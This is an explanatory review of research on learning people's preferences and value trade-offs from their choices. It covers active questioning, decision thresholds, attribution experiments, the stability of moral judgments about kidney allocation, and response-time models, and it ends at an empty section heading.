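Halving the region is harder with several weights because there are many directions in which to cut it. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied how to learn a person's ranking of n objects by asking them to compare pairs. They assume that each object has a known position in d-dimensional space and that the person prefers whichever object is closer to their ideal point. An optician similarly narrows down millions of possible prescriptions, usually with a handful of questions, by trying out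 lenses and asking "better or worse?"

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the objects in random order, and the person compares two of them only if earlier answers do not already imply the result. For n objects in d dimensions, the number of questions is on average at most a constant multiple of d·log n. For 100 films in two dimensions, there are 4,950 possible pairs and about 12 million possible rankings. Any method needs at least 24 yes-or-no answers to tell that many rankings apart, and the algorithm should need a number of the same order. If the pairs were chosen at random, the person would have to compare at least 3,500 of them, by Jamieson and Nowak's formula, to have an even chance of determining the whole ranking.

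These are averages. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the films produce a region with 99 sides, which may require at least 99 questions. The learner also has to know in advance where each film lies, meaning which considerations matter and how much of each the film offers. Jamieson and Nowak have a version that tolerates some wrong answers but needs more questions.

### When the right answer is uncertain

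An observer often can't ask questions and has to rely on decisions people have already made. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many such decisions it takes to learn how someone weighs two kinds of mistake. They call this problem inverse decision theory.

Their main example is an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can treat someone who isn't having one, or fail to treat someone who is. Only the relative cost of these mistakes affects the decision, so we can scale the costs to add up to one. Let c be the cost of unnecessary treatment and 1 − c the cost of a missed heart attack. If the evidence implies a probability q that the patient is having a heart attack, the expected cost of treating is c(1 − q), and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − c)q. Treating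 is at least as good whenever

q ≥ c

The doctor's threshold therefore equals the relative cost, c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment has a c of 0.1 and treats anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of a heart attack.

Laidlaw and Russell also consider whether to quarantine a traveler who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, everyone would let the traveler go, whether they care more about public health or about freedom of movement. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently. Similarly, a juror's decision in a case built on circumstantial evidence may reveal how the juror weighs convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty, while a decision to convict someone who has confessed and faces irrefutable evidence reveals nothing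 about this.

If the right answer is always obvious, q is always 0 or 1, and every threshold between them leads to the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably recover the threshold c in this case, however many decisions the observer sees. A system that learned to imitate a doctor only on obvious cases might therefore seem to share the doctor's priorities until it faced an ambiguous case.

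To locate a doctor's threshold c precisely, the observer needs to see decisions about patients whose probabilities of a heart attack lie just above and just below c. These aren't necessarily the patients whose diagnosis is most uncertain. A patient with a 50 percent chance of a heart attack is as uncertain as possible, but a doctor with a threshold of 10 percent will treat them without hesitation, and the observer learns only that c is at most 0.5.

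Let ε be the precision that the observer wants and p_c the density of cases near the threshold. The chance that any given case falls within ε above the threshold is then about p_c·ε, and the chance that it falls within ε below is the same. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if one of these two narrow bands is still empty after m decisions. The probability of that is at most 2·exp(−p_c·ε·m). To keep it below δ, the observer needs

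m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

If we ignore the logarithm, the number of decisions needed to reach precision ε grows as 1/(p_c·ε). If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and a precision of 0.01 takes about 100 decisions. If 95 percent of patients are obvious cases and only the other 5 percent are spread evenly, then p_c = 0.05, and the same precision takes about 2,000. To be 95 percent sure of reaching it, the observer needs about 370 decisions in the first example and 7,400 in the second. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor in every case.

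Of those 7,400 decisions, only about seven would involve a patient within one percentage point of the threshold. The treated patient with the lowest probability and the untreated patient with the highest would alone set the limits on c. If the observer could invent patients and ask the doctor about them, seven questions would be enough, with each one halving the remaining range. Laidlaw and Russell prefer real decisions where possible, because people often respond differently to described risks than to risks they have experienced.

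### Decision makers who make systematic mistakes

Doctors don't use every piece of evidence perfectly. In a hectic emergency room, a doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's probability from those two signs alone and look for the threshold on that scale. Laidlaw and Russell show that the same formula then applies, with p_c measured on the new scale. They require that a change in c shift decisions in only one direction, so that a doctor who becomes more cautious about missing heart attacks treats some additional patients and still treats everyone they treated before.

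If the observer doesn't know which signs the doctor uses, they must work out both the signs and the threshold, and the number of decisions in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a precision of 0.01, that factor is 10,000 instead of 100, before allowing for how many different rules the doctor might be following. The guarantee also requires a limit on how closely a doctor with one threshold and one set of signs can resemble a doctor with another.

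Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited data cannot identify c if the only assumption is that the doctor makes good decisions overall, because mistakes near the threshold do very little harm. Suppose that probabilities are spread evenly and a doctor's real priorities imply a threshold of 10 percent, but the doctor treats only patients above 20 percent. The doctor's expected loss is only about 11 percent higher than the minimum. An observer who took the behavior at face value would conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is nine.

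Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone can't separate wants from errors still applies to Laidlaw and Russell. They make the problem solvable by assuming a particular kind of error, in which people overlook or misjudge evidence but set the best threshold for the evidence they use. This seems more realistic for doctors than assuming that they randomly send home patients with obvious heart attacks, but it would fail for a doctor who chooses a threshold out of habit or fear of a lawsuit.

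### Hidden information and shifting thresholds

The calculation also requires the observer to know what the decision maker knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors correctly choose Treatment A for the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, an observer using a standard analysis may conclude that Treatment B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

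Hidden information can also make an easy decision look like a close one. Suppose a hospital's records imply an 8 percent chance of a heart attack for each of 100 patients, but the doctor can see that 25 of them look very ill. If the true probability is 26 percent for those 25 and 2 percent for the rest, a doctor with a 10 percent threshold will treat the 25 and send the others home. An observer who has only the records sees the doctor treat some patients and not others at the same apparent risk, and may conclude that the doctor is undecided at 8 percent, even though no patient's true probability was near the threshold.

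Benac and colleagues' method estimates the smallest amount of hidden information that would make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. It can indicate that the records may be incomplete, but it can't recover what is missing. It also assumes that the decision makers are experts, so it would attribute real mistakes to hidden information.

Even with complete records, the doctor's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities. A doctor who overestimates risk might treat patients whose true risk is 5 percent, believing it is 10 percent. The observer would then infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the doctor's own ratio is nine. Laidlaw and Russell assume that doctor and observer both know the true probabilities, and that the doctor minimizes expected cost. They acknowledge that people may not decide this way, and cite prospect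 theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, as an alternative.

Finally, the threshold has to stay fixed, but *Data for IRL* argues that how people weigh values depends on context and changes over time. It contrasts a discussion of nuclear disarmament with one of Covid-19 measures. Safety takes a different form in each, and freedom comes up only in the Covid-19 discussion, so an observer of the disarmament discussion could not learn how people trade safety against freedom.

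Laidlaw and Russell can handle differences between known groups by estimating a separate threshold for each. They suggest using this to test fairness, for example by checking whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. But each group needs enough close calls of its own. Gradual change is harder to handle because precise estimates take time. At ten decisions a day, a doctor who sees mostly obvious cases would need about two years to make the 7,400 decisions in the earlier example. If the threshold moved from 10 to 15 percent in that time, the doctor would at first treat patients with a 12 percent risk but later send such patients home, and no single value of c would fit the record.

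## Experiments on observers: which choices people find revealing

The calculations so far assume an ideal observer who works out exactly what each choice implies. Ordinary people judge one another's preferences without such calculations, and psychologists have studied since the 1960s which choices people find revealing. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs assumptions about how people choose, and these experiments give some idea of which assumptions people make.

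### Attribution theory

Attribution theory is the study in psychology of how people explain behavior. In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed a version called correspondent inference theory, which describes when observers take an action as a sign of a matching trait or attitude. In this theory, a free choice reveals more if the chosen option has few features that the alternatives lack, if it has drawbacks, and if most people would have chosen differently.

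Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers is the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie, but if every other box has a cookie and hers doesn't, she probably likes eggplant a lot. A teaching summary from JoVE similarly mentions someone who cancels a vacation to volunteer at a shelter. We also learn much more from an unusual choice, such as a game-show contestant picking a new bike over a new car, because nearly anyone would pick the car.

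Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested whether observers consider both how free and how unusual a choice was. In their first experiment, 51 American students read a short exam answer that either defended or criticized Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some learned that the writer could pick a side, and others that the instructor had assigned it. The students estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most anti-Castro) to 70. The students' own attitudes averaged 32.

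When the writer had a free choice, the average estimate was 60 for the pro-Castro essay and 17 for the anti-Castro one. When the instructor had assigned the side, the estimates were 44 and 23. Free choice therefore shifted the estimate by about 16 points for the unpopular opinion and about 5 for the popular one. The theory predicts a larger shift for the unpopular opinion, but the difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant in this experiment.

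The students also rated writers of pro-Castro essays 21 points higher than writers of anti-Castro essays even when the instructor had assigned the side. Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias and usually treat it as an error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that it can be sound reasoning if situations influence behavior without fully determining it.

Suppose that 10 percent of students support Castro. When told to defend him, 95 percent of supporters and 70 percent of opponents do so wholeheartedly, while the rest hedge. A wholehearted essay then raises the probability that its writer is a supporter from 10 to 13 percent. If writers can choose which side to defend, and 90 percent of supporters but only 5 percent of opponents defend Castro, the same essay raises that probability to 67 percent. Readers seem to assume that even assigned writers have some leeway. When a writer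 had to defend one side and produced a balanced essay, Jones and Harris's participants concluded that the writer opposed that side. With these made-up numbers, an assigned essay justifies a small inference. Whether 21 points is too much depends on how much leeway the writers actually had.

### Ranking 47 choices

Jones and Davis's theory doesn't specify how much each factor counts. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, looked for a single model that would. They gave 43 students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made between bags of candy. The bags held up to five kinds of candy in total, and the chosen bag always contained a particular kind, X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Another 42 students saw the same choices with electric shocks at different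 places on the body instead of candies, and ranked them by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp rank all 47 choices in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*. The table shows seven of them, with a higher rank meaning stronger evidence. The last column gives the model's probability that X is the person's favorite candy, which starts at 20 percent.

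| What the person chose | Average rank, candies | Average rank, shocks | Chance that X is the favorite candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only bag, with X and four others | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| One of four bags that all contain X | 11 | 13 | 20% |
| X and three others, over a bag of one | 13 | 29 | 20% |
| X alone, over a bag of one | 31 | 30 | 33% |
| X alone, over four bags of one | 42 | 43 | 55% |
| X alone, over a bag of three | 43 | 24 | 73% |
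| X alone, over a bag of four | 44 | 24 | 90% |

The model assumes that each candy is worth some number of points to the person, that a bag is worth the sum of its candies, and that the person chooses according to the logistic model, extended to more than two options. Inverse decision-making applies Bayes' rule to this model to infer the points from the choice.

In a simplified version, each candy is worth either 1 or 2 points, and the observer starts with a 40 percent probability that X is worth 2. If X is worth 2, the person will choose it over candy A 64 percent of the time, averaging over what A might be worth. If X is worth 1, the figure is 41 percent. After seeing the person choose X, the observer should therefore raise the probability that it is worth 2 to

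0.4 × 0.64 / (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.41) ≈ 51 percent

If the person also turned down a separate bag containing candy B, the probability rises to 56 percent. If the person chose a bag with X and A over one with B, it rises only to 45 percent, because the person might have chosen the bag for A. If both bags contained X, it stays at 40 percent.

The full model's ranking of the candy choices had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking. Two simpler rules did much worse. One ranked choices by how likely they would be if X were the person's favorite, and its correlation was −0.51. It ranked taking the only available bag near the top, since anyone would do that, including someone who loves X. The other ranked choices by how surprising they were, and its correlation was 0.74. One of its mistakes was to rank a choice among four bags that all contain X too high, because picking any particular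 bag is mildly surprising even though it gives no evidence about whether the person likes X.

Jern and colleagues also scored each choice on ten surface features, such as the number of candies turned down, and fitted the weights to the students' rankings. On choices left out of the fitting, this method's average correlation was 0.77, or 0.85 with a technique that limits overfitting. The inverse decision-making model, which had no fitted weights, had a correlation of 0.98 on the same choices.

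This supports the general idea of working backward from a model of choice more than the logistic model in particular, because two other formulas for how people choose matched the candy rankings almost as well, at 0.97 and 0.96. So we can't tell from the rankings how people think noise changes with the stakes, which determines how much a single dilemma can reveal.

The model did less well with shocks, where its correlation was 0.90. Nearly everyone would take one shock over four, so the choice that ranked highest for candy ranked in the middle for shocks. Students also disagreed about choices like taking four shocks, including X, instead of a single different shock. Such a choice suggests that the person tolerates all four fairly well, but not that X is the most tolerable. Ten of the 39 students in the final analysis ranked the cards much as if they were judging how well the person tolerated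 X, and 13 as if they were judging whether the person tolerated X best. Most of the others fitted neither pattern well. For 21 of the 39, a single surface feature matched their rankings better than the model did.

These results may not carry over to dilemmas, where people often have to accept a loss whatever they choose. Each card also showed only good things or only bad things. Jern and Kemp point out that everyday decisions usually mix the two.

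### Conflicting clues and repeated choices

Two of the theory's principles can conflict. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson asked people to compare two students who had each decided to babysit for a professor instead of going to the beach or working in the library. Newtson varied how many reasons there were for each option, and asked which student was more eager to please the professor. People judged a student more eager when babysitting had fewer other attractions and when the student gave up more attractions elsewhere. When these principles conflicted because one student gave up more but also gained more, people judged the other student more eager. Newtson could not explain why.

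Jern and colleagues repeated the comparisons using candy with 160 online participants and found results in the same direction. In the conflicting case, Lee chooses a bag containing candies X and A over two other two-candy bags, while Rachel chooses a bag containing only X over two other one-candy bags. Participants thought Rachel liked X more, as the model predicts. If Rachel loves X, she will very probably take it, because no other single candy can be worth more to her. Lee might love X and still prefer another bag because he doesn't care for A, so his choice is weaker evidence that he loves X.

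Jern and Kemp found that how the rejected items are divided among the options also matters. Participants saw choosing X over one bag of three candies as stronger evidence of a preference for X than choosing it over three bags of one candy each. In the first case the person gives up three candies, but in the second they could have had only one of the three anyway. For someone studying real decisions, the value of the best rejected alternative is therefore a better measure of sacrifice than the number of alternatives rejected.

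People also learn from repetition. Jern and colleagues' participants thought that three identical choices were stronger evidence of a preference than one. If choosers never made mistakes, the repeats would add no information, so the participants apparently expected some noise in people's choices.

### Inferring value from cost

In the candy experiments, a person gave up candy to get X. Choices can also take effort, and even infants seem to draw conclusions from how much effort someone will make. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, first showed 24 infants animations of a character that could jump over a barrier to reach one of two other characters, a square and a triangle. The character jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused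 a high one.

The character reached and refused each target equally often, so an infant could not tell which one it preferred by counting. The choices differed at the medium barrier, which the character jumped for the triangle but not for the square. Each target's value to the character lies between the most effort it accepted and the least it refused, just as the pay cuts a person accepts and refuses put limits on how much they value living near a parent.

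The infants then saw the character choose between the two targets with no barrier in the way. They looked for an average of 28 seconds when it went to the square and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle. Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise, which suggests that the infants expected the character to choose the triangle. The result was similar in two more experiments, in which another 56 infants saw ramps or gaps instead of barriers, so the infants were probably not just responding to the height of the jump.

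By about 13 months, infants apparently also judge how much someone values a goal by the danger accepted to reach it. In *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), a character made identical jumps over trenches of different depths to reach two targets, and never fell. Thirteen-month-olds looked longer when it later chose the target for which it had risked less, though the difference was only about three seconds. The jumps looked the same, so these infants must have been responding to what could have happened. Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on the same tasks.

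### Revealing answers and useful questions

According to attribution theory, surprising choices are the most revealing, while the mathematics of question design favors close calls, whose outcome is hard to predict. The two are compatible because attribution theory is about ranking answers the observer has already seen, and question design is about ranking questions before anyone has answered them.

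When someone makes the top-ranked candy choice, taking X alone over a bag of four, Jern and colleagues' model raises its estimate of X's value from 4 to 5.73 points. But under the model, this happens only about once in 1,556 times. Otherwise the person takes the bag, and the estimate falls by about 0.001. On average, offering this choice changes the estimate by about 0.002 points. Asking the same person to choose between X and one other candy changes it by 0.61 points on average, whichever they choose.

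Someone searching a long record of past behavior should therefore look for surprising choices, but a questionnaire should avoid questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way. Surprising choices are also the most vulnerable to unexpected noise. Suppose that one person in 100 grabs a bag without looking. About 0.5 percent of people would then take the single candy by accident and only 0.06 percent because they like it, so almost nine in ten of these seemingly revealing choices would be accidents.

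People seem to have some sense of which choices are revealing. Hurwitz and Schachner, in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, told participants that a stranger had picked one object from each of two sets. Without seeing the picks, participants judged which one would teach them more about the stranger. They favored picks from larger sets over smaller ones, and from sets that varied in style over sets that varied only in color. They also favored sets with no broken objects over sets with some, since broken objects would have left the stranger fewer real options.

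Personality psychologists have a related idea called situational strength. In the 1970s Walter Mischel distinguished strong situations, in which rules, incentives or social expectations lead nearly everyone to act alike, from weak ones, which leave room for people to differ. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so an observer can't tell cautious drivers from reckless ones there. The observer can learn more from how fast they drive on an empty road.

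Situational strength matters most to an observer who wants to learn how people differ. Drivers who stop at a red light may all care about safety, and stopping is consistent with that value, but it doesn't show how the drivers differ. This is another reason to doubt that high stakes alone make a choice revealing. A surgeon's decision may be a matter of life and death, but if a strict protocol determines it, most surgeons will do the same thing whatever their values.

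### Predicting what someone will do next

If observers' judgments closely match a model's, people reason much as the model does, but both could be wrong about the chooser's preferences. The choosers on Jern and colleagues' cards were hypothetical, so there was no later behavior to check the judgments against. A direct test would have observers infer real people's preferences from a few choices and then predict those people's later decisions.

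In *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, Li, Scalise and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a simulated robot. They showed 90 people routes the robot had taken across a park of grass and rock tiles. On some maps the robot preferred one kind of terrain, and on others it had no preference. After each route, participants drew the one they expected the robot to take across a new map. Each drawing's score was the cost of the robot's best route divided by the cost of the drawn one, so a perfect prediction scored 1.

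Turns helped when the robot had a preference. If it never had to step on the terrain it disliked, the average score was 0.62 for a straight route and 0.81 for a route with two turns. A robot that leaves a direct path to avoid rocks has accepted extra effort, much like the character that jumped the higher barrier. Two more turns didn't improve the score, probably because there were only two kinds of terrain and the first two turns had already shown which one the robot preferred.

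On other maps, the robot had to cross a band of the disliked terrain. These crossings lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.62. A participant who saw the robot on the rocks might conclude that it didn't mind them, even though every other route would have been worse. Many psychologists see a similar mistake in judgments of assigned essays, where readers give too little weight to what else the writer could have done.

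Participants could not tell that these crossings were misleading them. Their average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, even as their predictions became less accurate. When the robot had no preference, turns made predictions slightly worse because people looked for a reason where there was none. Predicting a person would probably be harder, since the robot's preferences never changed within a map and it always took the best available route.

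## Experiments on choosers: hesitation, inconsistency and response time

Unlike the robot in the park, people hesitate, contradict themselves and sometimes change their minds. They do so most when two options seem almost equally good, and in theory these choices reveal the most about how they weigh their values. How much an observer can learn from dilemmas therefore depends on how reliably people answer them.

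### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions up to 20 times over two weeks. In each of up to ten sessions, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Most pairs were random, but six came back in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of two studies, these six pairs appeared twice per session. The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

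The table shows the six pairs. Stability is the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more common answer, so it can't fall below 50 percent.

| Pair | Answers favoring the more popular patient | Average stability | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 7.5 s |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 7.5 s |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 7.8 s |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 9.8 s |
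| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.6 s |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 8.8 s |

In the second controversial pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants departed from their usual answer to this pair about one time in seven. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

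Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the second controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. They also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. The number of differences doesn't explain the changes either, since the options in the first easy pair differed on all five features, as did those in the controversial pairs.

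The closeness of the two patients' scores explained more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the logistic model and found that answers to the controversial pairs were less stable when the scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). This is partly circular, because the repeated answers also helped determine the weights. A larger follow-up avoided the problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and found the same pattern.

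In that follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analyzed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. They described patients by eight features and varied how many favored each patient. In the easiest pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. Answers were less stable when the split was two against two or four against four. Across the six pairs, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. These figures make people look steadier than they are, because some answers agree by chance. Someone who answered a pair six times at random would still match their own more frequent answer 66 percent of the time.

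In the logistic model, unstable answers are a sign that a question is informative, but a single answer can mislead, so it helps to ask the question more than once. If someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time and their lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match that usual answer about 95 percent of the time.

### When people can decline to choose

Boerstler and colleagues' participants had to pick a patient. In the pilot study for *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people answered 15 questions about kidney patients and could choose to flip a coin instead of picking one, while another 60 had to pick. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 percent.

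People who choose to flip a coin between two patients may still prefer one of them. In one question, 35 people chose the coin, 22 chose one patient and five chose the other. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient would give the first patient 64 percent of the vote, but among people who had to choose a patient, 90 percent picked that one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of all the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient.

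McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most of those who can flip a coin do so. They may think one extra drink a week is a reason to prefer the other patient, but too small a reason to decide who gets the kidney. An observer who saw only the forced choices would conclude that drinking mattered a great deal to them.

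People also choose the coin for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models separately to the answers of each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. For 27 percent of them, the best fit was a model in which people flip when the patients are too similar in value, and for another 21 percent it was one in which they flip when both patients seem deserving. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, fitted best for 28 percent. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an undecided answer doesn't always mean the person valued the two patients about equally.

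*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models rarely expressed indecision, and did so far less often than people, even when the option for expressing it read "Both patients deserve the kidney" instead of offering a coin flip. If an AI model stands in for a human annotator, its labels may therefore omit hesitation that a person would have shown.

### Trade-offs that are hard to compare

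Two questions can have the same utility gap between their options and still differ in difficulty. Shubatt and Yang's ratio, the utility gap divided by the total size of the differences between the options, is meant to capture this. It fits Boerstler and colleagues' first easy pair, in which the patients differed on all five features but four favored the same patient.

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on choices between goods with several features, between gambles, and between payments at different dates. For the goods, they told participants what each feature was worth, so the researchers knew the exact utility gap. The ratio predicted how often participants contradicted themselves just as strongly after the researchers controlled for that gap. In the choices about dates, people could receive up to $40, delayed by up to two years. They contradicted themselves on about 5 percent of the problems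 with the highest ratio and about four times as often on those with the lowest. People were also slower and less confident when the ratio was low.

These results count against the assumption that noise is constant, which implies that people answer questions with equal gaps equally consistently. Answers to large trade-offs, including dilemmas, therefore deserve less trust than that assumption implies, though how much less is unclear. In choices between gambles, Shubatt and Yang's model explained 72 percent of the variation in how often people chose each option, against 59 percent for cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people treat risk. This is good evidence for the ratio at stakes of a few dollars, but it doesn't establish that noise keeps growing at the same rate when a job or a life is at stake.

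Hard trade-offs can also distort answers in a consistent direction. In another experiment, 151 people considered gambles such as a 98 percent chance of $4.50 and a 19 percent chance of $23.50. When they chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, they usually took the safe one. When they stated the guaranteed amount of money each gamble was worth to them, they valued the risky ones more highly on average. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

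Shubatt and Yang explain the mismatch between prices and direct choices by how people use a list of prices. People who find a gamble hard to compare with the prices tend to value it near the middle of the list. A 98 percent chance of $4.50 is almost the same as $4.50 in cash, so people price it accurately. A 19 percent chance of $23.50 is harder to compare with cash, so people price it higher, closer to the middle. To test this, they asked other participants what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. This made the risky gamble easier to compare, and people valued the safe gambles more highly, in line with the direct choices. An experiment on delayed payments with 152 people showed the same pattern.

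The format of a question can therefore change the weights an observer infers. Suppose someone has little idea how much pay they would give up to live near a parent. On Shubatt and Yang's account, they would probably name a larger cut if the listed cuts ran from 0 to 100 percent than if they ran from 0 to 40. Asking more people, or asking the same person again, would not remove this error, since everyone's answers would shift in the same direction.

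### Noise around stable values, or values constructed while answering

Inconsistent answers can be interpreted in two main ways. People may have stable weights but apply them imperfectly, so an observer can recover the weights by averaging over many answers. Or people may work out what they value while answering, so their early answers reflect weights they no longer hold, or never really held.

Interviews offer some support for the second view. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain their choices between two kidney patients in three cases, two of which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had answered inconsistently. Four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign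 of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. Someone who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days could give different answers even if their values stay the same.

The interviews also cast doubt on fixed weights. One participant gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients were more alike in other respects. Others ignored differences below some threshold, or treated having one dependent the same as having two. Most said that weighing features described their approach well, but they could give only relative weights. Having to explain a choice may lead people to reconsider it, so participants who only click on an answer might change their minds less.

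Participants' priorities became clear only when the features they cared about favored different patients. When all those features favored the same patient, participants decided quickly, and their reasons did not show which feature mattered most. This supports the theoretical argument for asking about trade-offs, even if participants partly formed their priorities while deciding.

Repeated answers could in principle distinguish between the two readings. If values are stable and errors are random, answers a week apart should agree as often as answers a day apart. If people are still forming their values, their answers should drift and perhaps settle. In the study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

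The 196 participants with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been settling on what mattered to them, or getting tired. For another 153 participants, both the answers and the models fitted to them were unstable, and the weights appeared to change substantially. But the measure of change sums the differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise, and noisy answers would raise it even if the underlying weights stayed fixed.

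For these 153 people, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less accurately as more time passed. If each person's weights and error rate had stayed constant, the model's accuracy should have stayed level, so either their values were changing or they were becoming more careless.

Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison. Models fitted to two sessions from the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs on average, compared with 89 percent when a fixed rule that never erred replaced the person. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people changed how they decided, but someone with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes would also score below 89 percent. The right benchmark would be a simulated person with fixed weights who errs as often as the participants did.

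If the problem is noise, an observer should ask again and average the answers. If people are instead constructing their values, later answers may deserve to count for more, and it may help to let people reflect before they answer. The difference also matters for learners that choose their own questions. In simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), such learners coped well with errors on choices between nearly equal options but lost their advantage when the weights themselves varied a lot.

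### What speed reveals about easy choices

Easy choices reveal little in the logistic model because people nearly always make them the same way. But people make some easy choices faster than others, and their speed may show how strong the preference is. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide:

1. The person reads the question, which takes a fixed amount of time.
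2. A running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts toward the better option at a speed v, the difference in utility, and random jitter pushes it back and forth along the way.
3. When the total reaches a barrier at a or −a, the person chooses the corresponding option. The time since step 2 began is the decision time.

A cautious person has a higher barrier, and so is slower but more consistent. The chance of choosing the first option is

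P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

which is the logistic model again. The expected decision time is

E[T] = (a/v) · tanh(av)

or a² if the options are equally good. The second formula follows from the first. The total ends at a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so on average it ends at a(2P − 1), which equals a·tanh(av). The jitter averages out to zero, so the drift must account for all of this movement. Dividing the distance by the speed v gives the time.

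The table shows results for a barrier of 1, with time in the model's units. The last two columns give the Fisher information about the utility gap, first from the choice alone and then from the choice and decision time together.

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected decision time | Information from choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
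| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.071 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.0013 | 0.25 |

The person makes almost the same choices at gaps of 2 and 4, but takes about twice as long at 2. Adding the decision time multiplies the information by almost 190 at a gap of 4, but adds no information at a tie.

Close calls are still the most informative questions, but their advantage is much smaller. In this model, the information from choice and time together equals the expected decision time. Easy questions therefore provide as much information per second of deliberation as close calls do, and close calls provide more per second overall only because each question also takes time to read.

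This could make the information much less concentrated in a few choices. In the earlier record of 90 easy job choices, nine small close calls and one dilemma, the dilemma supplied 47 percent of the information when noise was constant. If the observer also knew the decision times, the person's barrier and how utility translates into drift, the dilemma's share would fall to 3 percent and the easy choices would supply 96 percent.

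If the observer had to work out that translation from the same 100 choices, the dilemma's share would return to 80 percent. A quick decision for the closer job could mean that the person values an hour highly, or that they react quickly to any difference. Easy choices that differ only in pay would show which. If the person decides as quickly between jobs that differ only by three hours in distance as between jobs that differ only by $60,000 in pay, an hour must be worth $20,000 to them, even though neither choice made them trade distance against pay.

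### Methods that learn from response times

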